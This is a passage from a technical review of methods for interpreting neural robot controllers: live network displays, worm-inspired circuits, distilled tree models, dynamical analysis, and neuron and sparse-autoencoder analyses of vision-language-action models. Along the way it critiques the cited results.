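| Updated weight | Current weights | Whenever the weights change |
| Normalization gain | Scaling for the display | When the developer adjusts it |
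| Bias | The constant added to each neuron's input | Once, unless it changes |

The last column gives a reasonable schedule, but the page doesn't prescribe it. The controller can be written in C++, Python or Lua, and NeuroVis works with a simulator such as CoppeliaSim as well as with a real robot. Manoonpong (2022) announced the release of the code with a tutorial in *Open-Source of Real-time Neural Visualization with ROS interface for Explainable AI*.

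NeuroVis can save its picture as a video, and developers can record the messages with rosbag. The messages are more useful because a developer can change the gains later and redraw the picture. Rosbag belongs to the older ROS 1, so developers using ROS 2 will probably need to adapt the node or use a bridge between the two systems.

### How large a network it can draw

The speed of the display depends on how much it has to draw. Srisuchinnawong and colleagues measured these approximate rates on a computer with a laptop processor and an entry-level Nvidia graphics card:

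| Neurons | Connections | Frames per second | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 | Fewer than 200 | 60 | 17 ms |
| 150 | 200 | 40 | 25 ms |
| 200 | 400 | 20 | 50 ms |

They define real time as at least 20 frames per second, so the last row is the limit by that standard. A faster computer would raise that limit, but probably not by enough for many networks that people train today. The hexapod's network is sparse, with little more than one connection per neuron. Two fully connected layers of 64 neurons each have fewer neurons in total than the hexapod's network, but 4,096 connections. If the drawing time keeps growing in proportion to the number of connections, each frame would take about half a second. Even if a computer could draw them fast enough, thousands of crossing lines would be impossible to follow.

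### The paper's comparison with other methods

Srisuchinnawong and colleagues compare NeuroVis with 13 other methods in a table, and NeuroVis is the only one with full marks in every column. These are nine of the other rows:

| Method | Structure | Dynamics | Plasticity | Memory | ROS | Real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | No | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Cross-correlation | No | Partly | No | No | No | No |
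| Gradients during training | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Curves over time | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Node-link diagram | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Topography map | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Neurorobotics Platform | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | No |
| Display for a worm-inspired controller | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Brain Simulator | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
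| NeuroVis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The row for feature importance, the family that includes saliency maps, is fair and perhaps generous. The method gets partial credit for dynamics on the grounds that it shows a pattern of activity but not how the activity spreads. However, a saliency map scores only the inputs.

The table as a whole is weaker evidence than it looks, because NeuroVis's developers made it and its columns are the features they built NeuroVis to have. A different tool would have come out ahead if the table had included a column for networks with more than a thousand neurons, or for exact values that a viewer can read off.

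In most rows, the rating of a whole technique is also based on one example, and some of the examples have little to do with robots. The one for feature importance is a network that diagnoses faults in structures, and the one for topography maps is a study of children's brain signals. The "no" for real time in the first row may be true of its example, but calculating a gradient takes only one backward pass, which for a small controller is easily fast enough to do while the robot moves. The table also leaves out *In situ TensorView*, which shows weights changing during training.

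The marks are also inconsistent. Srisuchinnawong and colleagues explain in notes to the table that curves and the Brain Simulator get partial marks because they suit only small amounts of information, yet NeuroVis gets full marks even though it slows to 20 frames per second at 200 neurons. Its mark for memory is also debatable, because a thick line shows that a weight is large but not whether the robot learned it a minute ago or its designer set it by hand. A viewer can tell only by watching the line grow, either live or in a recording.

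A developer considering another display can still use the table as a checklist, asking the same six questions about that display and adding any others that matter for their robot.

### Whether people can read it

The paper says that NeuroVis lets non-experts easily understand a network and will enhance users' trust, but it reports no user study. It doesn't test whether people can use NeuroVis to find a fault, name a gait from the ripples or work out the sign of a weight.

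*NeuroViz* (Sharma and Rawassizadeh, 2026), a newer tool with a confusingly similar name, is a browser program that animates the training of small feedforward networks, in which signals travel only from input to output. Green pulses run forward through the network, red pulses carry the error back, and each weight changes when the error reaches it. The program isn't made for robots and can't draw recurrent connections, so it couldn't display the hexapod's rhythm generator.

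In the NeuroViz study, 31 graduate students spent 5 to 7 minutes with each of seven tools and then filled in questionnaires. On a standard usability scale from 0 to 100, NeuroViz averaged 81.0 and TensorFlow Playground, an established teaching tool that doesn't animate the backward pass, averaged 77.8. The two tools did not differ significantly in usability, mental workload or trust. NeuroViz scored significantly higher than several other tools on usability. The analysis is too strict because it corrects for multiple comparisons twice, but correcting once doesn't change the result for NeuroViz against TensorFlow Playground.

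The result is a reason for caution about NeuroVis, since showing more of a network's inner workings didn't measurably increase students' trust compared with a simpler display. Participants explored the tools freely and then rated how clear and trustworthy they seemed, but nobody checked whether participants could explain or predict what a network did. One participant remarked that a newcomer "wouldn't necessarily understand what was going on" without more guidance. For a robot, a better test would be to plant a fault in a controller and compare how often developers find it using the live drawing and using ordinary curves.

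### Later displays and plans

In the original paper, Srisuchinnawong and colleagues proposed a 3D version, support for spiking networks, and a higher-level view that condenses groups of neurons. A developer repeated the plan for a 3D version on the ROS forum, in the thread *Real-time Neural Visualization with ROS interface for Explainable AI and Robotics*. The tool's page still presents only the hexapod uses from 2021 and doesn't mention a 3D version. The same group has since worked on making the controllers themselves easier to read.

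The paper also suggests using the display to find and remove rarely active neurons. This is risky in a robot. On a flat floor, the hexapod's obstacle chain would look useless, but if a developer removed it, the robot would not respond properly to the next obstacle.

Other groups have continued to draw individual neurons. *Innate Orientating Behavior of a Multi-Legged Robot Driven by the Neural Circuits* describes a legged robot controlled by a model of the whole nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. The display draws each neuron in its anatomical shape and colours it by voltage, so a viewer can watch a stimulus spread from sensory to motor neurons. The neurons' positions come from the worm's anatomy, whereas the designer of an artificial controller has to choose them.

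*iNNspector* (2024), a general tool for debugging deep networks, lets the user start with the whole model and zoom in on a layer until individual neurons and weights appear. Even then, it can draw only some of them, and it averages their activity over the selected classes of input. This makes larger networks manageable, but the average would erase a ripple moving along a delay line. The neuron causing a fault may also not be on the screen.

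## Building or reducing a controller so that it can be read

A drawing of every neuron stops helping once it has too many lines to follow. A developer can instead build a small network whose neurons have known roles, but this takes design work and limits what the robot can sense and do. Another option is to replace the trained network with a simpler model that copies its behaviour, but the copy may perform worse, and what the developer learns from it may not apply to the original. The developer can also keep the network and plot its activity in two or three dimensions, which hides the individual neurons and connections.

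### A worm's reflex that parks a rover

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists know what many of its circuits do. One of them, the tap-withdrawal circuit, makes the worm crawl forward or backward when someone taps its dish. Lechner, Hasani and Grosu reused this circuit as a robot controller in *Neuronal Circuit Policies* (2018). They kept its wiring of 11 neurons and 28 synapses and trained only the numbers that set how strongly and how fast each part responds.

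The neurons follow a biological model instead of the update rule from the first section. A synapse from neuron j to neuron i supplies the current

I_ij = w_ij · g(V_j) · (E_ij − V_i)

where V is a neuron's voltage, and g rises from 0 to 1 as the sending neuron becomes active. E is 0 mV for a synapse that excites and −90 mV for one that inhibits, so each synapse pulls the receiving neuron towards one of these two voltages. An exciting synapse pulls hard on a neuron at rest (−70 mV) and much less on one that is already active (−20 mV). NeuroVis, which colours a connection by the sender's activity and the weight alone, would need a different rule for this circuit.

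In the parking task, the four touch sensors receive a start signal, the rover's two position coordinates and its heading. The motor neurons set the rover's speed and turning. A program trained the circuit in a simulator by changing the parameters at random and keeping the changes that brought the rover closer to a series of checkpoints. The trained circuit then parked a real rover. Lechner and colleagues call the result reasonable but give no success rate.

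The neurons' activity during parking is easy to follow. The start signal activates the neuron AVM, and AVB then drives the rover forward and to the left. AVA takes over for the right turn. AVD is more active in right turns than in left turns.

But keeping the worm's wiring didn't guarantee that the neurons kept their roles. When the circuit learned to balance a pole, the neurons AVA and AVB worked against each other, one for each side, much as they compete in the worm. When it learned to drive an underpowered car up a hill, they did not fully oppose each other. A developer who retrains such a circuit has to check again that the neurons' labels match their roles.

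Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2018), in *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed*, replaced this reading by eye with a calculation. They plotted each neuron's activity against that of a motor neuron and counted how often the curve sloped up or down. For the right-turn neuron, they classed AVM, AVD and AVA as positive contributors, PVD, PLM and PVC as negative, and AVB and DVA as switching between the two. The printed rule can't have produced this result. It counts a neuron as positive if it has more than half as many upward slopes as downward ones, and as negative in the reverse case. A neuron with 60 upward and 40 downward slopes meets both conditions, and no active neuron could be classed as switching. The intended threshold was presumably twice, not half. Even with that correction, the method measures correlation, and a neuron's activity can rise and fall with the right-turn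 neuron's without driving it.

The same paper compares the circuit with other networks on three simulated tasks. The table gives average scores, and higher is better.

| Network | Pole balancing | Hill climbing | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm circuit | 1,169 | 92 | 2,587 |
| Same size, random wiring | 138 | 54 | 1,743 |
| Fully connected network | 1,177 | 96 | 1,272 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 629 | 98 | 1,589 |

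HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner with 17 sensor readings and six motors, too many for the circuit, so Hasani and colleagues added a layer of weighted sums on either side of it. The circuit did best on this task, but the randomly wired circuits also beat the two ordinary networks, so some of the advantage probably comes from the neuron model or the training method rather than the worm's wiring. The score of 1,169 for pole balancing appears to leave out failed training runs, since another table that includes them gives 866.

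The ordinary networks were also tiny, because Hasani and colleagues gave them the same number of cells as the worm circuit. In *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026) trained a network with two layers of 256 neurons on a later version of HalfCheetah, and it averaged 9,668. The ratio between the scores is only approximate because the versions and training methods differ, but a developer who chooses an 11-neuron circuit for a task like this should expect a slower robot.

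### Lane keeping, and a measure of readability

*Neural Circuit Policies Enabling Auditable Autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and others, 2020) extended the idea to keeping a car in its lane. Its neural circuit policy (NCP) steers with 19 neurons and 253 synapses. The NCP borrows the worm's general layout, in which sensory neurons feed interneurons, interneurons feed command neurons, and command neurons feed one another and the motor neurons. A much larger convolutional network first reduces the camera image to 32 numbers for the NCP, and that network is no easier to read than any other.

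Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, tested whether NCPs are more readable than other small networks. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activity from the robot's state. Every path through the tree is a rule, such as "the back thigh is bent this far and the front shin is moving this fast". A neuron with few rules is easier to describe. It also helps if each rule belongs to one neuron, which they measured with the mutual information gap:

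gap = (information from the best neuron − information from the next best) / uncertainty about the rule

Take a case with 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a rule applies. If the best neuron gives 0.5 bits of information about this and the next best gives 0.1, the gap is 0.4. A gap near zero means several neurons share the rule. The full formula also corrects for rules that overlap.

| Network | HalfCheetah: gap | Rules per neuron | Score | Driving: gap | Rules per neuron | Distance without a crash |
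|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.18 | 5.7 | 5,187 | 0.14 | 4.9 | 100% |
| GRU (recurrent) | 0.18 | 5.8 | 3,857 | 0.16 | 3.9 | 92% |
| LSTM (recurrent) | 0.15 | 5.6 | 4,123 | 0.20 | 4.3 | 100% |
| ODE-RNN (continuous time) | 0.19 | 6.0 | 3,473 | 0.16 | 5.3 | 42% |
| CfC (continuous time) | 0.16 | 5.9 | 5,195 | 0.14 | 5.5 | 99% |
| NCP | 0.22 | 3.9 | 5,823 | 0.39 | 4.1 | 100% |

The NCP had the largest gap in both tasks and performed no worse than networks of comparable size. In HalfCheetah, one of its command neurons followed the phases of the gait, and that neuron's tree separated stance from flight. Another command neuron peaked when the runner touched down too early or began to flip forward, so a developer could use it as an alarm. In the driving task, one neuron made finer distinctions when the car was to the right of the lane's centre.

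The rules are less reliable than these examples suggest. On a real robot the true state may be unknown, so Wang and colleagues also inferred the rule from the neuron's activity alone. Only 59% of the conditions in the rules inferred for the NCP were true of the robot at that moment in HalfCheetah, and 60% were in the driving task. The other networks were mostly worse. Wang and colleagues did not ask people to read the rules, relying instead on earlier evidence that people take longer over long explanations. Two of the researchers, Ramin Hasani and Daniela Rus, also helped to develop NCPs.

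### A controller that grows a column for each skill

*Growable and Interpretable Neural Control with Online Continual Learning* (Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, 2025) describes GOLLUM, a controller for a hexapod with 18 motors. Its neurons have roles assigned in advance, whereas training determines what each neuron does in a worm-inspired circuit. The neurons are arranged in a grid, in which each column holds one skill, such as walking on a soft mat, and each layer has one job. The first layers recognise the terrain and select a column. In that column, the neurons in a ring become active one after another, and the remaining layers turn this rhythm into leg positions.

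A ring has four neurons, two for swinging the legs and two for pushing off the ground, so a reader can tell a neuron's role from its number. Neuron 10 in the pattern layer is the second neuron of the third column and represents the second pose of the third skill. Single weights can be read too. In one example, the weight from pattern neuron 4 to the first motor is about −0.8, which is the position the motor is told to reach when this neuron peaks.

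The controller adds a column when the reward falls below its predicted range and, at the same time, at least one sensor reading leaves its own predicted range. The new column has about 200 parameters and starts as a copy of the skill in use. Training then changes only the active column's motor weights, which protects the older skills. A separate set of weights lets the active column use poses from the others.

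Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong tested this protection by letting the robot learn to walk on a level floor, then on slopes of 10°, 15° and finally 25°, which was too steep for it. When it returned to the level floor, the robot again earned a reward of about 1.8. A version with a single column earned only 0.4, because learning not to slide down the slope had overwritten its walk. With borrowing switched on, the reward later rose to 2.6, and the weights showed that 64% of the borrowed contribution came from the skill for the 15° slope.

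The columns also reveal mistakes. When the robot moved onto sloping paving stones, it switched to its skill for the thin mat, because the sensor readings were more like those from the mat. The reward stayed low, and the controller grew a new column. Someone watching only the robot would have seen it walk badly, but a developer watching the columns could have seen that it had mistaken the paving for the mat.

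On a level floor, the real robot reached nearly 10 cm/s after about ten minutes of learning, twice the speed of a hand-designed controller on the same robot. In simulation, ordinary deep networks trained with two standard methods reached only 2 cm/s. This is good evidence that GOLLUM learns faster than deep networks, but not that it ends up walking better than they do. Deep networks normally get far more practice, and some of the methods in the paper's comparison train 4,096 simulated robots at once.

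Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong also fitted decision trees to the controllers. GOLLUM's tree had about 70% fewer nodes than the other networks' trees, and it reproduced the commands more accurately than the deep networks' trees did. As with the NCPs, this measures simplicity, not whether anyone understood the result.

To make GOLLUM readable, its designers had to restrict every skill to a form chosen beforehand, a loop of four poses. The controller senses the ground through the tilt of the body, the state of the motors and two numbers for colour (the average hue and its spread). These inputs are enough to tell a mat from gravel but not to find a can of soup.

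### Copying a gait into a simpler model

A developer who already has a well-trained network may prefer to copy it. Acero and Li (2024), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*, trained networks for four gaits on a simulated Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 joints, and copied each into three kinds of model. Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) adds up one curve per input and a small map for certain pairs of inputs, so every part can be plotted. Symbolic regression searches for a formula by combining sums, products, sines and similar pieces.

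A copy trained only on recordings of the network walking makes small errors that lead to positions the network never visited, and it has no example of how to recover. Acero and Li therefore had the network and the copy take turns issuing commands. At first the network issued every command, then every second one, and by the end only every eighth. For each position, the program recorded what the network would have done and trained the copy on that. Ten minutes of simulated walking was enough, compared with 205 hours to train each network.

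| Gait | Fit of boosted trees (R²) | Fit of EBM (R²) | Fit of formula (R²) | Best copy's reward compared with the network's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.68 | Over 10% higher |
| Trot | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 3% higher |
| Pace | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 2% higher |
| Bound | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.66 | Nearly 7% higher |

R² is the share of the variation in the network's commands that the copy predicts. The trees and EBMs kept the robot walking for the whole test on their own, and the best of them scored slightly higher than the networks, usually because they kept it closer to the requested speed. The formulas couldn't keep the robot going for more than a couple of strides. With the network's help, the formulas generally matched the other copies, but their performance fell quickly once the network supplied fewer than one command in six for the walk and trot, or one in four for the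 pace and bound.

The successful copies may have lost abilities that the test didn't measure. The networks had trained on speeds from −1 to 1 m/s and on turning, but the copying used only forward speeds from 0 to 0.75 m/s. A developer who needs the robot to back away from a wall would have to include backward motion in both the copying and the test.

A good copy can also be long. At the common default of 100 trees per output, one gait for 12 joints takes 1,200 trees. The EBM is easier to inspect. One of its maps for the trot shows how the command to the front left hip depends on the hind right thigh. The map is close to zero except where that thigh's previous command and current position have opposite signs, which suggests that the hip adjusts when the thigh lags behind its command.

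The usual objection to this method is that reading the copy shows how the copy works, not how the network does. Acero and Li's results support this objection in two ways. A copy that scores 10% higher than the original can't be working in quite the same way. And although the trees and the EBMs both fit the network closely, they ranked the inputs differently, so at most one of the rankings can be right about the network. Joint positions, foot heights and previous commands rise and fall together in a steady gait, so a model can probably predict the next command from any of them, and the network may use yet another combination.

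Despite this objection, the developer can use the copy to predict what the network will command during ordinary walking, which it does well, but can't conclude from the copy alone that the network ignores foot height. To find out, the developer can change the foot height in a recorded observation and run both models. The objection no longer applies if the copy replaces the network on the robot, but then the developer has a new controller to test. That controller will also be harder to improve, because standard reinforcement learning methods need a model with gradients, which trees lack. Acero and Li trained networks first for this reason.

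### Plotting the activity in a few dimensions

The third choice leaves the controller as it is. If a network has 256 changing numbers, its state at each moment is a point in a 256-dimensional space, and the point traces a loop as the robot walks. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the points vary most. Plotting the points along the top two or three directions usually shows the loop.

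The plot becomes more useful once it includes the fixed points, the states in which the network would stay if its input didn't change. If F is the network's update and x a constant input, a fixed point h* satisfies

F(h*, x) = h*

A program calculates the matrix of derivatives of F at h* and its eigenvalues to determine how small deviations from h* change. A deviation shrinks in directions where the eigenvalue's size is below 1 and grows where it is above 1. The point is an attractor if all deviations shrink, and a saddle point if some shrink and others grow.

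The two-neuron rhythm generator from the first section is small enough to work out by hand. If both neurons are at zero, they stay there, so zero is a fixed point. The derivatives at that point are the four weights, and the eigenvalues are 1 ± 0.049i, with a size of √(1 + 0.049²) ≈ 1.0012. Any small activity therefore grows by 0.12% per update as it circles around zero, until the tanh function limits it. The rhythm would die out without this instability.

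Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023), in *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, compared two recurrent controllers for a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Training followed the effects of each change back 16 time steps (320 milliseconds) for one controller and four (80 milliseconds) for the other. The first reliably recovered from sideways pushes of at least three times the robot's weight. The second, which the researchers call fragile, recovered from pushes of 1.5 to 2.5 times the robot's weight, depending on the side.

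| | Robust controller | Fragile controller |
|---|---|---|
| Attractors | 2 | 2 |
| Saddle points | 1 | 4 |
| Marginally stable points | 0 | 1 |
| Told to stand, with sensor inputs at zero | Stands still | Steps in place |

The extra saddle points fit the restless behaviour in the last row, since activity near a saddle point drifts away instead of settling. They are a doubtful explanation for the weaker response to pushes. Rush and colleagues analysed only one network of each kind, and another training run might have given different numbers. They also calculated the fixed points with the sensor inputs at zero, whereas a robot that has just been pushed receives strong signals. A third controller, which had no recurrent connections and therefore no fixed points of this sort, withstood pushes better than the fragile one.

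They supported the plots by nudging the activity of the robust controller while the robot walked. A nudge along the loop shifted the timing of the gait, but one at right angles to the loop had almost no effect. In both cases, the activity returned to normal in less than half a gait cycle. The fragile robot kept walking when they reset its recurrent activity to zero, which suggests that it relied more on its sensors and less on short-term memory.

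### Phases of a running robot

A related method divides the movement into phases. Yasui and colleagues recorded 5,000 steps of their HalfCheetah runner and reduced the 17 numbers describing its body at each step to two. They then grouped similar points into ten phases, choosing the number of groups that made the next group most predictable. The runner usually repeated phases 0 to 5, in which it was in the air, landed on its front leg, pulled its rear leg in, leaned back and took off. After phase 5, it returned directly to phase 0 in 276 of 546 cases. In 244 cases, it first went through phases 6 to 9, in which it leaned further back, landed on its rear leg or both legs, and jumped again.

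They fitted a separate EBM to each phase. In phase 5, the body's pitching speed influenced the commands much more before a detour than before a normal stride. An EBM fitted to the whole run, like those of Acero and Li, would probably not have shown this because pitching speed matters so briefly. But the comparison doesn't prove that pitching speed triggers the detour. A developer could test this by changing the pitching speed in the simulator during phase 5.

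Yasui and colleagues conclude that the network has internally acquired these phases. Their method can't show that, because it groups the positions and speeds of the body and uses no data from the neurons. Any controller that made the robot run in the same way would produce the same ten phases. Their network also has no recurrent connections, so it can't store the phase and has to compute it from the body's position at each step. Most phases last only one step. Of the 622 moments in phase 1, just five led to another moment in the same phase. To show the network itself, a developer would have to group its activations, which the same program could do.

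### What each choice preserves

The methods differ most in what they keep of the four ingredients.

| Method | Structure | Dynamics | Plasticity | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small designed network | Every connection | Every neuron's activity | Yes, if it learns while running, as GOLLUM does | Yes |
| Copy, while the network runs the robot | No | Only how commands follow from inputs | No | No |
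| Copy that runs the robot | Its own trees or curves | Yes | None, because the copy is fixed | Only previous commands and similar inputs |
| Activity in a few dimensions | No | Yes, in summary | Only by comparing plots from before and after training | Short-term, but not which neurons hold it |
| Phases of the body's movement | No | Of the body | No | No |

Only the small designed network can be shown without leaving anything out, and it is the only option a developer usually has to choose before training. Plotting the activity takes the least effort because it changes nothing on the robot, so it is a sensible first step for a recurrent controller that already works. A copy explains the controller more completely than a plot if it is accurate enough to replace the network.

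### Readable models or large ones

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, made the best-known case for readable models in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Her argument, like the objection to copies, starts from the problem that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model everywhere, nobody would need the model. People who rely on the explanation don't know where it is wrong. Rudin also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate. She argues that when the inputs are meaningful quantities, a simple model often does as well as a complicated one, although it takes more skill and effort to build.

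Walking fits this description well because joint angles, foot heights and body tilt are meaningful quantities. Acero and Li's trees controlled walking as well as the networks they were derived from. A developer should have a good reason to keep using an unreadable network to control a robot that only has to walk.

The main argument for large networks comes from tasks where nobody can supply such inputs. A robot told to put the soup in the basket starts with camera images and a sentence. No pixel means anything by itself, and a designer can't list every object or instruction in advance. None of the readable controllers in this section works directly from images. The lane-keeping circuit depends on a convolutional network, GOLLUM reduces its camera image to two numbers, and Acero and Li leave cameras to future work. A VLA handles thousands of objects and phrasings because it learned from far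 more examples than anyone could turn into rules.

Many robots could combine the two, with a large network choosing where to go and a small one moving the legs. If the robot then walks to the wrong place, the developer can read the target that the small network received. If the target is wrong, the fault is in the large network, and feature methods for VLAs are the more practical way to investigate it. If the target is correct, the developer only has to check the small network's few hundred connections and the motors.

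## Summarising a network too large to draw

OpenVLA has 7 billion weights. At one pixel each, they would fill about 844 screens at 4K resolution (3,840 × 2,160 pixels), and the picture still wouldn't show what the network does while the robot moves. A readable display of a network this size has to be a summary, and the developer has to choose its units. The simplest choice is the network's own neurons.

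### Reading a neuron as words

A transformer's neurons are in its feed-forward blocks. Häon and colleagues write the output of such a block as a sum over them:

FFN(x) = Σ_i f_i(x) · w_i

Here f_i(x) is the activity of neuron i for the input x, and w_i is the neuron's row of output weights, which is the same for every input. The neuron multiplies w_i by its activity and adds the result to the token. Häon and colleagues call w_i the neuron's value vector.

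A language model's last step turns a list of this length into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a program can apply the same step to a value vector. Suppose each list had only two numbers, with "up" at (1, 0), "slow" at (0, 1) and "cup" at (−1, 0). A neuron with the value vector (2, 1) would score 2 for "up", 1 for "slow" and −2 for "cup", so a reader would label it "up".

Häon and colleagues picked ten value vectors at random from each layer of π0 and of PaliGemma, the model π0 started from, and read the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each vector. They counted a vector as having a pattern if at least four of the 30 tokens had something in common, a lenient test, since the other 26 could be anything. Patterns were about as common in both models, so training on robot data had not disrupted the way the network represents vocabulary. They estimate that under 25% of neurons were rewired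 for predicting actions and say that a large fraction of the rest represent clear concepts.

Grant and colleagues sorted all 16,384 neurons in a layer of π0.5's backbone by the kind of word they favour:

| Kind of word | First layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Motion verbs | 25.8% | 40.3% |
| Objects | 22.3% | 17.7% |
| Gripper state | 6.1% | 18.2% |
| Spatial relations | 10.1% | 7.0% |

The shift from objects to motion fits the idea that the backbone works from what the robot sees towards what it should do. The percentages are less trustworthy. These groups and a fifth, for direction, cover 97% of the neurons in the last layer, far more than one would expect to have a clear meaning. The program compared each neuron with a prepared list of words, so it could probably put a neuron in a group even if the neuron had no meaning of its own.

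Reading neurons this way takes no training data, which is why Häon and colleagues chose it, but it requires a vocabulary. OpenVLA and the π0 variant they studied output actions as tokens, whereas the action expert in π0.5 outputs movements directly, so it has no vocabulary for interpreting its neurons.

### Do neurons mix unrelated concepts?

A neuron's label is of little use if the neuron also does several unrelated things. For years most researchers thought such neurons were normal. Their best-known example was a neuron in an early image-recognition network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation, called superposition, is that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction spread over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts. A space with thousands of dimensions has room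 for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, so the concepts hardly interfere with one another. On this view, a developer has to separate the concepts before interpreting the network.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped find the original examples, said that he had misread them. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, he examines the language model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. He reports that roughly 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% he did not yet understand. He argues that much of what looks like mixing is a neuron extending its original job to related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". He concedes that the percentages depend on what counts as a single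 job and on how much weak activity is included.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for a question about the password cracker John the Ripper and for a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The two inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron adds the name John both times. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This supports Häon and colleagues' method, which uses the vocabulary of the network's final output to interpret neurons in its middle layers.

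According to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings. Hilton's objection and Cammarata's figures can both be right, because someone can know what most of the parts do separately without knowing how they produce an answer together.

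The number of parts is a problem too. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activity in the specialised blocks of a 35-billion-parameter model, and its prediction error rose by 2.9%. A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 models needed to stay within the same error limit. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. π0.5's backbone, PaliGemma, is built on an older Gemma. If its share were in the same range, a faithful display of it would have to show 3,500 to 6,200 neurons per layer for every token, however clean each one is.

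Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She expects superposition in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each token carries from layer to layer, but not in the neurons of the feed-forward blocks. If she is right, a developer can interpret the neurons directly but still needs another tool for the residual stream, which robotics researchers have mostly studied. The dispute has so far drawn on language and image models, and nobody in it has checked the neurons of a robot controller.

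### Splitting an activation into features

The tool for the residual stream is the sparse autoencoder. In the version that Grant and colleagues use, it turns an activation h into a list of feature strengths z, and then turns z back into an approximation ĥ:

z = TopK( W · (h − b) )

ĥ = Wᵀ · z + b

Each row of W is the direction of one feature, and b is a learned offset. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. No one specifies the features in advance. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the squared difference between h and ĥ, with an extra term that brings unused features back into use.

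For example, suppose the activations consist of two numbers, the three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the offset is zero and k = 1.

| Activation h | Strengths before TopK | Kept | Reconstruction ĥ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 3, 4, 5 | Feature 3, at 5 | (3, 4) | 0 |
| (3, 1) | 3, 1, 2.6 | Feature 1, at 3 | (3, 0) | 1 |

Both numbers in the first row are high, yet a single feature describes them perfectly. In the second row, the autoencoder does not reproduce the 1 at all. A person names the features afterwards by looking at the video frames in which each one is strong. For feature 3, they may find that the gripper is closing in all of those frames.

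Real autoencoders work the same way with more numbers. Grant and colleagues use four or eight times as many features as there are numbers in the activation and keep 64 of them per token. The extra features let the autoencoder separate concepts in superposition.

It also assumes that a concept is a direction, and that the strength along that direction shows how much of the concept is present. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single direction that pushed a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. He had searched for such a direction, so ordinary features may fit the assumption better. Still, a feature that means "grasp" at its usual strength need not mean "grasp harder" at ten times that strength.

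### Most of the features belong to one scene

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of a VLA's features in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*. They trained autoencoders on four layers of π0.5's backbone, four layers of its action expert and several layers of OpenVLA. Unlike Grant and colleagues, they used only as many features as there are numbers in the activation, because larger sets left far more features unused.

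The display is a heatmap under a strip of camera frames. Each row represents a feature, and its colour shows how strong the feature is at each moment of the episode. When a row looks interesting, the viewer can search for the other episodes in which that feature is strongest. A feature counts as interpretable if its activity consistently coincides with something a person can identify in the robot's movement or the scene. By this standard, 95 of 120 randomly chosen features were interpretable.

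Four features from one layer track nearly all of a pick-and-place task in LIBERO. Feature 128 rises as the gripper lines up above the object. Feature 1129 fires at the grasp and again when the robot sets the object down, so a task with two objects produces four bursts. Feature 1902 grows steadily between grasp and release as the object nears its destination. Feature 445 responds when the last object arrives. On DROID, a larger and more varied dataset from real robots, another feature responds to pinch grasps of thin objects such as plate edges and towels, and is about half as strong when the gripper holds a can.

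Features like these are rare. Most of the others respond to a particular scene or a few similar episodes, and Swann and colleagues call them memorised. To sort thousands of features automatically, they measured how each one behaves in the training data:

- the share of episodes in which it is ever active (coverage)
- how many times it switches on in those episodes (onsets)
- its average peak strength
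- how long it stays on, as a fraction of the episode (run length)

A logistic regression then turns the four numbers into the probability that a feature is general.

| Model and training data | Features classified | General | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, DROID | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, one LIBERO suite | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |

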